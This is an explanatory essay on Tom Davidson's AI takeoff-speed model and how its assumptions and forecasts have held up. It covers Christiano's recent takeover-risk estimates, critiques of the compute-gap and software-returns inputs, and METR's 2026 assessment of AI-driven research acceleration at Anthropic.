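Christiano's argument relied on weaker AI transforming the world before stronger AI could take it over. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy (about 3% of world output), outside AI research, when it first became able to disempower humanity. In that case, the years before a takeover could look fairly ordinary, as Yudkowsky expected. Davidson didn't put the chance higher because $3 trillion corresponds to AI performing only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he thought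 AI would probably be able to perform more than 85% of them before it could disempower humanity. Companies would also be working hard to make money from AI in the meantime.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared Davidson's takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now expects something at least as steep. He opened the first of three public lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. In the second lecture, on November 10, he said there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years, and that AI systems building their successors could speed it up rapidly. Josh Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, also reports that he thought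 progress had accelerated over the past year. His clearest example was mathematics, where he argued that the advances of October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He thought it was messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but AI companies are investing far more in automating it.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on November 16 as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member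 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft.

Christiano attributes the short timescale to the feedback at the center of Davidson's model. He told Patel that AI development is increasingly automated, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labor going into AI research. He bases this argument on the current state of AI research rather than on his 2018 essay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016.

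Davidson's probabilities are for how long takeoff lasts, so they are not directly comparable with Christiano's one-in-three chance, which is for a date. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, takeoff would have lasted under a year only if AI could not yet readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in late 2026.

It would, however, cast doubt on Christiano's old criterion. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and world output doubled over the following year, takeoff would be slow in his sense only if output had already doubled over the previous four years. Growth at the 2010s rate of 3 to 4% a year would have raised it by only 13 to 17%. Takeoff could therefore fail his test even if AI's abilities had improved without a jump.

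## Have the model's main assumptions and forecasts held up?

Davidson's forecast dates now look too late, mainly because developers have raised effective compute much faster than he assumed. His estimate of how long takeoff lasts is harder to judge. It depends on the effective FLOP gap, which nobody can measure until AI has reached both ends of it, and on how much AI speeds up its own development, which outsiders have only just begun to measure.

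### The gap of four orders of magnitude

Davidson had no direct evidence for the gap, so he combined several indirect comparisons, including how much language models improved between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI increased training compute roughly a hundredfold, and the correlation between human brain size and IQ. Training on long tasks suggested a wider gap, because a system that works for weeks before learning whether it has succeeded needs more compute for each piece of feedback. The difficulty of automating only part of a job suggested a narrower gap.

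*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a published review of Davidson's draft, rates his handling of evidence from AI progress within single skills as a severe problem. The gap in his model is between tasks that are easy for AI and tasks that are hard for it, and the reviewer doubted that progress within one skill reveals much about that. In Go, the range from beginner to champion may overstate the gap, since only the very best players earn a living from the game. It may also greatly understate the gap, because data about Go doesn't show how much harder some other job is to automate. AI had already passed through the whole human range in some fields before it entered that range in others.

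The reviewer also objected that Davidson appeared to average several lower bounds as if they were estimates. If one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least one order of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four orders of magnitude, but averaging the two would give two and a half.

The reviewer thought comparisons between tasks were much more relevant, and inferred a gap of at least four orders of magnitude from language models' results on different tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, might add another four or more, for a total above eight. However, that total covers the range from the easiest language task to the hardest trial-and-error task, while Davidson's gap starts at 20% automation. He put a further two orders of magnitude between 1% and 20%, so part of the reviewer's total would come before takeoff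 begins.

The argument from partly automated jobs has a different weakness. Davidson treated the time firms need to reorganize as a reason for a narrower gap. A delay and a narrower gap both shorten takeoff, but the reviewer pointed out that they have different effects when AI is improving itself. Runaway growth requires each new system to start work almost at once, and a fixed delay prevents that no matter how narrow the gap is.

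AI in 2026 is still uneven, which supports the reviewer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. This unevenness suggests a wide gap but doesn't show how wide.

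### Faster growth and a lower AGI requirement

A re-run of the model, posted on LessWrong in 2025, replaced its growth rates with newer measurements by Epoch AI. Each year, developers were using four to five times as much physical compute in their largest training runs, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Together, these gains made effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original interactive model.

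The pace rose from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year to about 1.1, which is 2.7 times as fast. The post's figure of five times compares the yearly multipliers instead. The error is still large, because at the new pace developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in under four years without any further acceleration, compared with about eight in Davidson's simple calculation. Much of the difference comes from software, which he had expected to improve by only about a third each year.

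The re-run also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for AGI from 1e36 FLOP to about 2e32. Its author guessed that late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP. Under Davidson's assumptions, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.3. Starting from 1e27, that gives about 2e32 FLOP.

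| Version of the model | Full automation | Relies on the 2.5% guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | about 2040 | no |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 | no |
| Lower AGI requirement only | 2032 | yes |
| Both changes | late 2028 | yes |

The author then allowed for slower growth in spending and tried more and less aggressive inputs. The resulting mean was 2030, and the conservative scenario gave 2035.

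There was little evidence for the 2.5% figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the leading models of 2024 could match researchers who had between half an hour and four hours for a task, depending on the test. Turning that into a share of all research tasks was guesswork, as the author more or less admitted. But the exact share has only a modest effect on the forecast. If the true figure was 10%, the same arithmetic gives an AGI requirement of about 3e31, which brings the date forward by less than a year at 12-fold growth.

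Another problem is that the author placed a share of *AI research* tasks on a scale meant for tasks across the whole economy. Davidson thought AI research would be easier to automate than other work. If so, systems that can do 2.5% of AI research tasks can do less than 2.5% of other tasks, and AGI is further away than the re-run suggests.

In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, are roughly in line with this. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

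### One number for progress

Davidson's model treats a better algorithm as extra compute. A reviewer objected that some improvements give AI new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones. One example is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if one more improvement like this led to AGI within a few years, and saw no way for the model to represent it.

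Even an improvement that does act like extra compute can be worth more in a bigger training run. The reviewer took figures from a 2021 comparison of two designs for speech models, the older LSTM and the newer transformer. As training compute C grows, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.167) for LSTMs and C^(−0.197) for transformers. The two designs perform equally well at C₀, about 3.5e18 FLOP. Above that, an LSTM matches a transformer only when

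C(LSTM) / C₀ = [C(transformer) / C₀]^1.18

Switching to a transformer is therefore equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute at 1e24 FLOP and about 1,400 times as much at 1e36 FLOP. Anyone who measured the gain at 1e24 and treated it as fixed would underestimate it by a factor of about 150 at the scale where Davidson expected AGI. With three such breakthroughs, the error would grow to a factor of several million. These estimates are shaky because they extend one pair of curves across more than 17 orders of magnitude, but they show how a single software multiplier can go wrong.

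Davidson's model had an option for trading training compute against thinking time, which he left off by default. The reviewer wanted it on because developers had good reasons to make the trade, and calculated that longer thinking might replace up to about three orders of magnitude of training compute. Developers have since made this trade with reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving the option off therefore pushed the model's forecast dates too late.

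Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds on the objection to a single measure of AI ability with a model that separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Models that use a single measure imply that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

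Progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips and staff only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Without capability gains, the tasks AI can't do limit progress, and without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates the returns to research for each, similar to Davidson's r for software, and both figures have to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Sustained acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations.

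Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Davidson's 2023 model, because it tracks the share of tasks AI can perform. But every software improvement in the model raises both that share and the number of AI copies developers can run, so it can't represent a period in which AI gets cheaper to run without becoming able to perform more tasks.

### Returns to software research

Davidson's 2023 best guess for r, the returns to software research, was 1.25, slightly above the threshold of 1 beyond which fully automated research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress with the growth of research effort and again concluded that r was probably above 1. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that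 range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

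The most serious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million automated researchers with the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms also mean experiments need less computing power. Whether this is enough depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, but small runs may miss methods that work only at the largest scale.

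The reviewer's transformer example suggests that new algorithms become more valuable as compute grows, but also that their value may be hard to see in small experiments. Davidson and James Tillman discuss what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works. Tadepalli's 49% leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it is probably too high if that compute is a bottleneck.

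### Acceleration at Anthropic

Until late 2026, estimates of this feedback relied mostly on historical data from before AI did much of the research. METR had a chance to look at it directly for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

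The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

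Even so, outsiders can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this material could help other AI developers. The speedup also surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

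Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth in training compute also drives progress and had not sped up, so algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If research labor and computing for experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raised her rough estimate to ten times because several months of faster progress had also used up easier discoveries. Anthropic staff informally reported an increase of about twelve times.

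Cotra's estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 26% figure. Under the production function in Davidson's 2023 model, automating 26% of research tasks can multiply labor by at most about 2.5, even with unlimited AI work on those tasks. A tenfold increase requires AI to take over at least 54% of research tasks. Automation may have risen further after August, and AI can also make people faster at tasks they still do themselves, which the formula doesn't count. Cotra's estimate may also be too high.

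In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether it did, because experiments are a separate use of chips. In the formula Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if experiment compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if experiment compute also doubles. On this account, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. However, the argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and data on its actual spending on experiments would be better evidence.

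Davidson took the assessment as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

- **From better AI to more research labor.** He now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index had produced a surprisingly large increase in labor.
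- **From more labor to more total research effort.** He updated only slightly. The doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speedup at several times today's pace.
- **From more effort to better AI.** He thinks this link is a bit stronger, since some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably came from progress simply being easier than before.

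Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore put more weight on the last stage, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot. Tadepalli argues that experiment compute did. Davidson concluded overall that "it could still go either way."

OpenAI's evidence is less specific. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that technical and non-technical teams in practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. That describes how widely OpenAI uses AI, but not what share of tasks AI could take over.

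Anthropic's 26% is closer to what Davidson had in mind, but it can't be placed on his scale from 20% to 100% either, because it measures the work AI did in one company's research, while his scale measures what AI could readily do across the whole economy. Tadepalli points out that each developer reports different statistics, and that nobody knows whether these matter most for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

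### Later models

Newer models keep Davidson's basic loop but replace the parts their builders trusted least. Epoch AI's GATE (2025), for example, still converts effective compute into a share of automated tasks. Davidson set the wake-up point and the spending that followed it by hand, whereas GATE calculates how much investment is worthwhile, given the expected returns and the cost of expanding quickly.

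The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, focused on AI research in its AI Futures Model (2025). The model keeps Davidson's use of effective compute and diminishing returns, but ties the automation of coding to the length of tasks AI can complete and treats skill at choosing experiments as a separate ability.

That model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR found it hard to understand and too sensitive to its assumptions about task length, so in early 2026 he built a version with eight parameters. With deliberately conservative inputs, his median date for automating 99% of AI research was around 2032.
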